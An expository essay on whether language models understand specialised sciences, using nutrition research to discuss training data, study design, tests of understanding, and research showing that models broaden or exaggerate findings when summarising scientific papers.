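# Language Models in Specialised Sciences: Gaps in Understanding, Fine-Tuning and Expert Feedback

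## How a language model learns a science and how nutrition research produces evidence

A large language model is a computer program that learns to generate text by training on a very large collection of existing text. Developers train a general-purpose model for all subjects rather than adapting it to one field. People ask such models about specialised sciences, and the answers are fluent whether or not they are right. In tests on medicine and nutrition, researchers have found them overstating study findings and giving flawed dietary advice. Developers can respond by training a model further on material from one field (domain fine-tuning) or by having specialists correct and score its answers (expert feedback).

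Nutrition is a difficult case for both fine-tuning and expert feedback because its studies often disagree, and much of a nutrition scientist's skill is in judging how much to trust each one.

### How a model learns

The first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (2025), a review written for clinicians, explains that models of the ChatGPT type predict each token from the ones before it. The training procedure compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next in the text. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Pretraining does not mark which sentences are true, so a model that learns to continue sentences about vitamin D and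 bones picks up whatever people commonly write on the subject, including both sound findings and popular mistakes.

The make-up of the training text therefore matters. Many developers keep it private, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which web pages make up 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Their crawler did not bypass paywalls, so it could collect a subscription paper only if a free copy was online.

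Most of the web is not scientific writing. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) classified more than 90 snapshots of a public web archive, the latest from August 2023, and found that home pages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents. Science was among the rarest subjects, along with law and finance. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted pages by topic and separately by format, since a page about health may be a research paper, a news item or a forum thread. Developers do adjust the mix of pages used for training. The Olmo team, for example, discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Even so, a model's training data probably contains the claim that red meat causes cancer far more often in articles about studies than in the studies themselves.

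A freshly pretrained model only continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example questions with the answers wanted, and the model learns to produce similar answers. In preference training, a human judge, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and earns a reward when the result is good. *ZGCM-1* (September 2026), an open model, was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and its gains come from tasks such as mathematics and code. A program can check a sum, but it can seldom check whether a diet study supports its conclusion.

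Post-training uses much less computing than the work that precedes it. Developing the base model, which is the model before post-training, took over 90% of the computing for Olmo 3. For the larger model, this stage took about 47 days, compared with 9 for post-training.

### Weights and input

A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. Without help, the model can draw only on the nutrition knowledge stored in those weights, which goes out of date. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this stored knowledge from text that a user puts in the prompt and from documents that a search system fetches. Fetching documents when a question is asked is called retrieval. The prompt and the documents are both input, which the model can use for the current answer but does not keep. The web pages used to train Olmo 3 go up to the end of 2024, so they do not include the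 new dietary guidelines that the US government issued in January 2026. Fine-tuning could add these guidelines to the model's weights, while retrieval would put them in its input and leave the weights unchanged.

*KScope* (2025) compared nine models on four sets of questions, with and without a supporting passage. The passage raised the share of questions that models answered correctly and consistently on every set, but the gain was smallest on Hemonc, a medical set. In some cases the added text left models guessing at random, so supplying the right document does not ensure that a model uses it well.

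### Measuring what people eat

Nutrition scientists study how long-term diet affects health, but they can't observe everything people eat for years, so they rely on people's own reports. A food frequency questionnaire asks participants how often they usually eat each food on a list. Food records are more detailed and are either diaries or interviews about the previous 24 hours. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that records track true intake better, but most large studies have used questionnaires because they cost less. Intake of total energy, protein, potassium and possibly sodium can be measured objectively, but these measurements are too expensive for large samples.

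Those few measures show how large the errors can be. In a 2003 study of nearly 500 adults, researchers gave participants water with traceable hydrogen and oxygen to measure how much energy they burned. Men under-reported their energy intake by up to 36% on food frequency questionnaires and up to 14% on 24-hour recalls, and heavier people under-reported more, according to *Enhancing Capacity for Food and Nutrient Intake Assessment in Population Sciences Research*. Researchers cannot find these errors by checking one kind of self-report against another, because recalls, diaries and questionnaires agree strongly with each other even though all of them are inaccurate when compared with biological markers (Ravelli and Schoeller, 2020, *Traditional Self-Reported Dietary Instruments Are Prone to Inaccuracies*).

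Questionnaires are still useful because their error shrinks substantially once researchers adjust for total energy, as *Dietary assessment methods in epidemiological research* reports. They therefore measure the composition of a diet better than the total amount eaten. In an analysis of a single food, the remaining error makes a real link to disease look weaker. When an analysis includes several foods or nutrients, the error can push an estimate up or down unpredictably, according to *Can we use biomarkers in combination with self-reports*.

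### Cohort studies and trials

Most evidence on diet and disease comes from cohort studies, in which researchers record what a large group of people eat, follow them for years and compare disease rates between those who ate more of a food and those who ate less. The weakness of these studies is confounding. If people who eat a lot of processed meat also smoke more, smoking may explain their extra heart attacks. Researchers adjust for smoking statistically, but the adjustment is only as good as their measurement of smoking. *A method for sensitivity analysis to assess the effects of measurement error* warns that a badly measured confounder can make a food with no effect appear to have a sizable one, even after adjustment.

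An association between diet and disease can also arise because the disease changed what people eat. In a Spanish survey, people who ate more ultra-processed food were less likely to have diabetes. According to *Ultra-Processed Food-Rich Dietary Proxies, Dietary-Pattern Context, and Cardiometabolic Outcomes in Spain*, one of the more plausible explanations is that people restricted their diets after diagnosis. Unlike surveys taken at a single moment, cohort studies limit this problem by enrolling people before they fall ill.

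A randomised trial addresses confounding directly by assigning diets by chance, so in a large trial the groups should differ in little else. Participants can see what they are eating, so a placebo is rarely possible outside trials of supplements. The main difficulty is keeping people on their assigned diet. Many return to old habits, and Schwingshackl, Schünemann and Meerpohl (2020), in *Improving the trustworthiness of findings from nutrition evidence syntheses*, call dropout of 40–50% fairly common among people living at home. Researchers can supply every meal, but that is very expensive and unlike the way people normally eat.

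In the Women's Health Initiative, a large, long-term American trial, the organisers aimed for a gap of 14 percentage points between the low-fat and comparison groups in the share of energy from fat, but achieved 8. *Factors associated with successful dietary changes in an energy-reduced Mediterranean diet intervention* reports no significant reduction in breast cancer, heart disease or deaths after eight years. That result could mean that cutting fat has little effect on these outcomes, or that the women did not cut enough fat for an effect to be detected.

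Because disease takes so long to appear, many trials measure a substitute outcome that changes quickly and that researchers expect to predict the disease, such as cholesterol for heart attacks. A claim such as "this diet protects the heart" may therefore rest on eight weeks of blood tests. *Unprocessed red meat and processed meat consumption*, a 2019 guideline panel report by Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, left such measures out of its evidence reviews because improvements in them often fail to bring patients the expected benefit.

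*Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues, 2025) matched 64 pairs of trials and cohort studies that addressed nearly the same question. In the 54 pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, such as getting cancer, the trial's risk ratio divided by the cohort's was 1.00 on average, which means the two designs gave nearly the same results overall. However, nine of the 54 pairs differed by more than chance would readily explain, and a new pair could be expected to have a ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 1.56. Only six of the 64 pairs concerned foods, while 40 concerned vitamins and other nutrients, so the average is weak evidence about meat or nuts. Schwingshackl and colleagues cite two well-known failures, in which cohorts linked fibre to less bowel cancer and vitamin E to less heart disease, but later trials found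 no benefit.

### From studies to advice

Because single studies can mislead, researchers compile systematic reviews, in which they gather all the studies on a question using a search method fixed in advance and judge the quality of each. Their judgements depend on the tool they use. Of 20 cohort studies of the Mediterranean diet and stroke, all rated as high quality on one common checklist, but on a stricter one 13 had a moderate risk of bias and seven a serious risk. Many reviewers then apply GRADE, a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Under its standard rules, trials start at high certainty and cohort studies at low. A guideline panel turns the result into advice, which also requires deciding how much a given benefit is worth to people.

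Researchers commonly express the size of an effect in two ways. Relative risk compares one group's risk with another's, and absolute risk is the proportion of people affected. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review from June 2026, reports an 11% higher risk of type 2 diabetes for people who eat up to 57 grams of processed meat a day. If 100 in 1,000 people would develop diabetes anyway, an 11% increase adds 11 cases. If only 10 in 1,000 would, it adds about one. A reader needs the starting risk to work out how many extra cases the 11% represents.

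### Why the same food is harmful and harmless

Research on meat shows how these choices combine. A European cohort study of 448,568 people, *Meat consumption and mortality*, found a 14% higher death rate among people who ate at least 160 grams of red meat a day than among those who ate 10 to 20 grams. After the researchers corrected for errors in the dietary reports, only processed meat still had a statistically significant link with mortality. Two newspapers could therefore report the study in opposite ways. A later synthesis, *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat*, put the intake with the lowest risk at zero grams a day, with an uncertainty range from zero to 200 grams, or about one steak.

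Johnston and colleagues went further and suggested that adults continue eating red and processed meat as they do now. They labelled this a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence, and three of the 14 panel members voted to recommend eating less. They had no trials of processed meat, but their cohort data linked eating three fewer servings a week with 1 to 12 fewer cases per 1,000 people over about 11 years, depending on the disease. The panel considered this reduction very small. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, replied that 12 fewer cases of diabetes per 1,000 people is not trivial for a whole country. Harvard's Nutrition Source objected in *New “guidelines” say continue red meat consumption habits, but recommendations contradict evidence* that the advice contradicted a large body of research. The dispute is only partly about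 data, because the panel graded cohort studies more severely than other guideline writers had, advised individuals rather than governments, and gave weight to how much people like meat.

Official advice can also be inconsistent. An independent expert committee normally supplies the scientific basis for the US dietary guidelines. For the 2025–2030 edition, the Trump Administration set out a second review in *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* to correct what it called deficiencies in the committee's report. The guidelines kept the old limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat. They also appear to encourage butter and beef tallow, which are high in saturated fat, as the American Society for Nutrition complained in *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* (2026). A model that answers "guidelines recommend limiting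 saturated fat" is correct but omits this inconsistency, which a dietitian would probably mention.

A nutrition scientist who reads that red meat raises the death rate by 14% will want to know how the researchers measured meat intake, how else heavy meat eaters differed from other people, and how many extra deaths the 14% represents. Do general-purpose models lack something that such a specialist has, and if so, does fine-tuning or expert feedback supply it?

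## What deep understanding of a scientific field consists of

Domain understanding is the ability to explain a field's findings, judge how well the evidence supports them and apply them to new cases. Hubert and Malfatti note in *Towards Ideal Understanding* (2023) that scientific understanding comes in degrees, so a dietetics student may have some, but less than a nutritional epidemiologist.

People often take other abilities, such as recalling facts, as signs of understanding. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) treats recall as necessary but not sufficient, because someone can retrieve information without being able to use it. A student can also use a field's vocabulary correctly without understanding it, for example by writing "after adjusting for confounders" in the right place without being able to name a confounder.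 Passing an examination is better evidence, but an examination contains only a few of a field's questions, and its designers assume that people who can answer those can answer most of the rest. Fluent writing is probably the weakest sign. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the Eliza effect, the human tendency to see understanding in any machine that produces human-like language. The effect is named after a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled some of its users.

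General-purpose models recall facts, use technical terms, pass examinations and write well. Researchers have to test separately whether the models also understand a field.

### Five abilities and one study

In a hypothetical cohort study, researchers in one country follow a large group of adults over 55. The people who eat the most olive oil have a hazard ratio for heart disease of 0.80 compared with those who eat the least (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.98). About 5% of those who eat the least develop heart disease during the study.

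A hazard ratio compares how fast two groups develop a disease, so 0.80 means a rate 20% lower. When a disease is uncommon, the hazard ratio is close to the ratio of the two groups' risks, so the risk among people who eat the most olive oil is about 0.80 × 5% = 4%. The absolute difference is about one percentage point, or 10 fewer cases per 1,000 people. The interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Its two ends give risks of 3.25% and 4.9%, so the true difference could be as large as 17 or 18 cases per 1,000 or as small as one.

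Someone who understands nutrition research can do at least five things with this result that a tester could check.

| Ability | Question | Shallow answer | Expert answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful reading | What did the study find? | Olive oil prevents heart disease. | Among adults over 55 in one country, those who ate the most olive oil developed heart disease at a rate about 20% lower than those who ate the least. That is roughly 4 people in 100 instead of 5. |
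| Critical appraisal | Did olive oil protect these people? | Correlation is not causation, so more research is needed. | Perhaps. People who eat a lot of olive oil may also smoke less and eat more vegetables, so it matters how well the researchers measured those habits. The interval ends at 0.98, so a little leftover confounding could explain the whole result. |
| Weighing conflicting studies | A trial found no significant effect of olive oil. Which study is right? | The trial, because trials are better than cohort studies. | Possibly both. If the trial's interval runs from 0.75 to 1.15, it includes 0.80. It also matters how long the trial lasted, whether people kept to their assigned oil and what the comparison group ate. |
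| Applying a finding to a new case | Should a 35-year-old who cooks with rapeseed oil switch? | Yes, it would cut the risk of heart disease by 20%. | The study had nobody that young and did not compare the two oils. If this person's risk over the same period is 0.5%, even a real 20% reduction would prevent one case per 1,000 people. |
| Knowing when the evidence is insufficient | How much olive oil a day is best for the heart? | Two tablespoons. | Nobody can tell from this study. It compared high intake with low, and food questionnaires measure exact amounts badly. |

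Some of the shallow answers would earn marks in an exam. "Correlation is not causation" is true, but it applies to every cohort study, so it doesn't help a reader judge whether this one is better or worse than most.

Other writers divide understanding similarly. Barman and colleagues propose three levels of question, which from lowest to highest require a person or machine to retrieve information, explain why something happens, and work out what would have happened in different circumstances. An example of the highest level is how the hazard ratio might change if participants had reported their olive oil intake less accurately. It would probably move towards 1, since such errors usually make a real link look weaker. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), which is about what human scientists should keep doing themselves, distinguishes comprehending a claim and its limitations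 from being able to challenge and reject it. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) proposes that a machine has understood a theory if it can recognise the theory's consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

The first and last of these proposals fit physics better than nutrition. A physicist can often work out from a theory what should happen. Nutrition science has few theories precise enough for this, so its specialists spend more of their effort weighing imperfect studies and recognising when those studies don't settle a question.

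### Whether text alone can give understanding

Some researchers deny that a language model could understand anything, however well it answers. The best-known argument is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation from any amount of text, because it is given the expressions but never the things people use them to talk about.

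In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and takes the place of one speaker. It manages small talk, but when the remaining speaker describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can reply only "Cool idea, great job!", because it does not know what coconuts or ropes are. Later a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller described the same emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

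The argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs or with other information about what the text refers to. Today's post-training also goes beyond predicting text. Current models give sensible replies to requests like the one about the bear, which counts against the argument as a prediction about performance, since Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be exposed eventually. Good replies can't refute the argument if it is a definition of meaning, but such a definition doesn't help a dietitian decide which answers to distrust.

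*Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that people define most words through other words and take only a few as self-evident. To use "justice" correctly, a model needs to master the word's relations to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. On this view, it is a mistake to demand anything more. The argument is more convincing for some nutrition terms than for others. A textbook can define a hazard ratio entirely in words and symbols, whereas feeling full after a meal is a bodily sensation. An epidemiologist who appraises a cohort study also works mostly from text and numbers, though they may remember how hard it is to fill in a food questionnaire honestly.

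In a 2022 survey cited by Mitchell and Krakauer, 480 people in natural-language processing were split on whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing and 49% disagreeing. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are compact mental models of cause and effect that people can build from little data. Language models rely instead on vast numbers of statistical correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether enough correlations could serve the same function as concepts, or even amount to a new, non-human kind of understanding.

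Correlations can also produce right answers for bad reasons. BERT, an early language model, was almost as good as people at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they altered the questions to remove these cues, BERT did little better than guessing.

Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). In people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar tasks, and Mitchell argues that this is still not true of language models. In one example, researchers at Apple took a simple sum about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant remark that five of them were smaller than average. Changes of this kind made every model they tested do substantially worse. Those tests date from 2025 or earlier, and Mitchell also mentions that AI systems have won gold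 medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so newer models may well solve the kiwi problem. Mitchell's broader claim that success on one problem is weak evidence of success on the next is harder to dismiss.

### Understanding as reliable performance

According to the functional view, understanding requires only reliable performance on new cases. Barman and colleagues point out that teachers assess students by setting questions and exercises, never by inspecting the mechanism inside their heads. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) adds that once models do well on one test of understanding, AI researchers move on to another that is arguably harder. Chess, for example, was a measure of machine understanding for nearly 50 years, and researchers abandoned it once machines played well.

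Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define the functional view exactly. They start with a set of questions, each with a probability of coming up, and a score from 0 to 1 for every possible answer. A person or machine understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0, is tiny, for example below 0.001. Advising someone to replace their heart medicine with olive oil would presumably score 0. The definition allows ordinary mistakes. It also allows "I don't know", which is occasionally the best answer available, as it is for the last question in the table.

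Checking the condition on ridiculous answers takes many questions. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is ridiculous, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen questions with no ridiculous answers, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. In a specialised science, experts would have to grade all the answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest also asking for explanations, because a correct explanation implies correct answers to many similar questions, so the tester needs fewer. In 2024 they judged that language models met their definition only in very narrow subjects, such as naming capital cities.

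For someone deciding whether to rely on a model's answer about diet, this is the most useful of the philosophical positions because it leads to a test, though nobody has built an agreed one yet. In *Does AI understand what it produces?*, Middlebrooks reports that Henk de Regt, a philosopher who worked with Barman on the three levels of question, was still exploring a common measure for people and machines in November 2025. The plan to save effort with explanations also depends on the assumption that a model able to explain a concept can use it.

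### Explaining a concept and then failing to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption. They argue that short examinations work for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if any human interpretation of the concept that gives the right answer to all of them is also right in every other case.

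A language model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model had to define a concept, judge whether examples fitted it, produce examples of its own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it misjudged about 27% of examples, where random guessing would misjudge 50%, and it failed about 40% of the tasks of producing or editing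 one. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

In a further test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified it as one or the other. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in about a third of cases, compared with under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step. But o3-mini was less consistent than GPT-4o when the models had to write new questions, answer them and grade their own answers.

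*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people don't work the way the keystone idea requires, since students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and its examples for psychological biases came, oddly, from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The post also complains that the paper inflates its figures by doubling them. Mancoridis and colleagues do report the 27% as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means chance, but they doubled only the figure for judging examples. The post halves the other two figures too, which makes those failures look rarer than they were. Its author still accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly.

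The objection about people seems right. Without human scores, nobody can say that these failures are unique to machines, and Mancoridis and colleagues support that claim only with selected examples. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to judge several examples correctly as well as define the concept, but passing it predicted later success only slightly better. So for these models, a correct definition was a poor guide to correct use, however people would have scored. None of the concepts came from medicine or nutrition.

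*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts, some of them medical. It measured whether a model agreed with its own earlier output, not whether it was correct, so the results don't update the failure rates from 2025. Agreement still varied widely between models and tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.89 when models checked a single example they had written and 0.60 when they checked a list of examples.

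Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with a collection of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical examination. Much of the link came from a test in which a model gave a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then had to judge that reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare such answers to advice on urgent symptoms that is roughly right but omits the warning signs. The evidence is weak because only ten models were tested, and within any one model, consistency did not predict which concepts would cause problems. Still, a model can make the same mistake every time, so consistent answers still need checking.

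### What a multiple-choice score can show

Most tests of models' medical knowledge use multiple-choice questions, because a computer can mark them. A model that gets 95% of a random sample of new questions right should get about 95% on other questions of the same kind. A very low score on clear questions shows that a model lacks the facts or can't use them. But a high score is weak evidence of how well a model does other tasks. Picking "confounding by smoking" from four options is much easier than thinking of smoking unprompted while reading a study of olive oil.

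Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, measured how well language models could do on a medical test without any relevant knowledge. A physician invented an organ, the Glianorex, and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded this into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. The models tested, mostly from 2023 and 2024, averaged 64% without ever seeing the textbooks. Two physicians rated the quality of a sample of the questions at nearly 7 out of 7, but each scored 27% on it, about what guessing would give.

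Since nobody could know anything about the Glianorex, the models must have found clues in the questions and options. Griot and colleagues conclude that the models relied on superficial cues, test-taking strategies and made-up reasoning. However, language models wrote the questions and may have left patterns that other language models pick up more easily than people do, so examinations written by people could contain fewer such clues. On a real medical examination a model can also use what it knows, so the result doesn't mean that 64 points of its score there come from guesswork. It does mean that the same score can reflect different amounts of knowledge in a model and in a doctor.

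Exam scores also call for caution because the questions may already be in the training text, in which case the model needs only to remember the answers. Small changes in wording can also affect scores. Griot and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which swapping brand and generic drug names lowered them by up to 10%. Mancoridis and Hitzig had models rewrite questions so that "none of the above" became correct, and found that a model could answer the original question, rewrite it properly and then fail to choose "none of the above".

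Better formats remove some of these problems. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) had models write out the chosen answer instead of giving its letter, and in some questions select every correct statement from a list. Five statements allow 31 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% when picking one option out of five. But models can still recognise the correct answers among those listed. A test of the five abilities would need open questions about studies published after the model's training ended, and specialists to grade the replies. Faithful reading is probably the easiest of the five to grade, because the grader can compare a model's summary with the study.

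## Summaries that claim more than the study found

A language model can misreport a study even when the full text is in its input, because what it learned in training also influences the output. People often write about food in short general sentences such as "oats lower cholesterol", so a model probably tends to produce one even when the study reports something narrower. A summary also has to leave things out, and details such as the participants' ages or the length of a trial are easy to drop because the sentence reads well without them.

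In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes in wording, shown here with invented sentences about oats.

| Change | Original | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a quantified result to a generic statement | About 70% of adults with high cholesterol respond to a daily bowl of oats. | Adults with high cholesterol respond to a daily bowl of oats. |
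| From past to present tense | Eating oats every day lowered cholesterol in adults over 60. | Eating oats every day lowers cholesterol in adults over 60. |
| From a description to a recommendation | Adults who ate oats every day had lower cholesterol after eight weeks. | Adults with high cholesterol should eat oats every day. |

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text as generalised if its conclusions contained at least one generic statement, present-tense description of results or recommendation, so changing the researchers' "lowered" to "lowers" was enough. A generic statement covers a whole category with no quantity attached, so a reader can't tell whether it applies to some, most or all of it. Changing the past tense to the present extends a result from the people in the study to other people and times. A recommendation needs more support still, because it also depends on harms, costs and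 alternatives that the study may not have measured.

### How often models broadened a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee chose four models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. The models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some prompts simply asked for a summary, some told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and some told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee report that two researchers classified every text, that a third, who did not know where each summary came from, classified 100 of them, and that agreement between the researchers was high.

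Summaries most often changed a result into a generic statement. In response to the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic statement in 51 of its 200 summaries, moved a result into the present tense in 41 and introduced a recommendation in five. The next table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts, which every model summarised. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee did not try that prompt.

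| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| *Older models* | | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| *Newer models* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
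| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. These figures are percentage-point increases over the 100 original abstracts, 20 of which already had generalised conclusions. DeepSeek's summaries had generalised conclusions in 46% of cases, and LLaMA 3.3's in 93%. When the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of the 80 cautious conclusions, or about nine in ten. The newer models rarely made the opposite error, and never narrowed more than seven conclusions in 100.

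Newer models were often worse. The rate rose from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3 and from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising research because none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 40%, which is twice the abstracts' rate and almost the same as the 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among six models with a significant increase. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 set in their methods.

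Overall, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate rose from 46% to 87%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception to the overall pattern. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy in the prompt makes it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They tried only one wording, so another might work better. A commentator in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* also suggested that analysing the prompts more deeply might have improved or clarified the results.

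Reducing a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. However, many chatbot websites don't let users change this setting.

### Comparison with summaries written by people

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by experts for clinicians. These expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

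*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's press release about the study, describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times as likely", but odds are not probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, their odds would be 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 0.54 for the models, which correspond to a probability of 0.54 / 1.54, or about 35%. The models would then overgeneralise three and a half times as often as the experts. If the human rate were 40%, the same odds ratio would imply 76% for the models, which is less than twice as often. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare in both groups.

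The figure of 4.85 is also an average over very different models. The regression results imply an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed directly rather than through the ChatGPT website, and about 29 for DeepSeek, though the second estimate is very imprecise. If the human rate were 10%, the models' rates would be about 19% and 76%. Claude was not part of this comparison.

The human writers also set a high standard, since they were specialists writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have reasons to make research sound exciting, might overgeneralise more. They also didn't tell the models who the readers would be. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that these three models were less careful than expert medical writers.

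### Whether broader wording is an error

The psychologist Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that Peters and Chin-Yee's headline figure measures departures from the wording of abstracts without showing which departures were unreasonable. Grawitch adds that readers expect a summary to do some interpreting, and that the discussion sections of papers routinely generalise further than the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as errors.

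The data partly support this objection. Generalised conclusions were already common in the original abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals (88 of 100), though uncommon in the medical ones (20 of 100). Some of the changes counted as overgeneralisation also look harmless. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less obesity-related cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the group, the comparison and the cautious verb.

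Other changes could affect someone's treatment. In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. In LLaMA 3.3's summary, the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses and duration and added the claim about safety. Another abstract described its results as supporting a Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned this into advice that such patients, particularly men, should consider the diet as a preferred approach.

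Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a broad statement can be justified, but they did not check whether the ones they counted were. If dozens of trials support it, "oats lower cholesterol" is a fair statement about oats, though still a poor summary of one eight-week trial. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated generic conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did, and that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge. The paper also warns that a generic statement can hide differences between people even when the result is robust, and that models may not allow for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Both warnings matter in nutrition, where a statement like "red meat raises the risk of death" hides the disagreement between studies and the question of how much meat.

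The share of summaries that would actually mislead someone is therefore probably lower than the rates in the table, but nobody has measured it.

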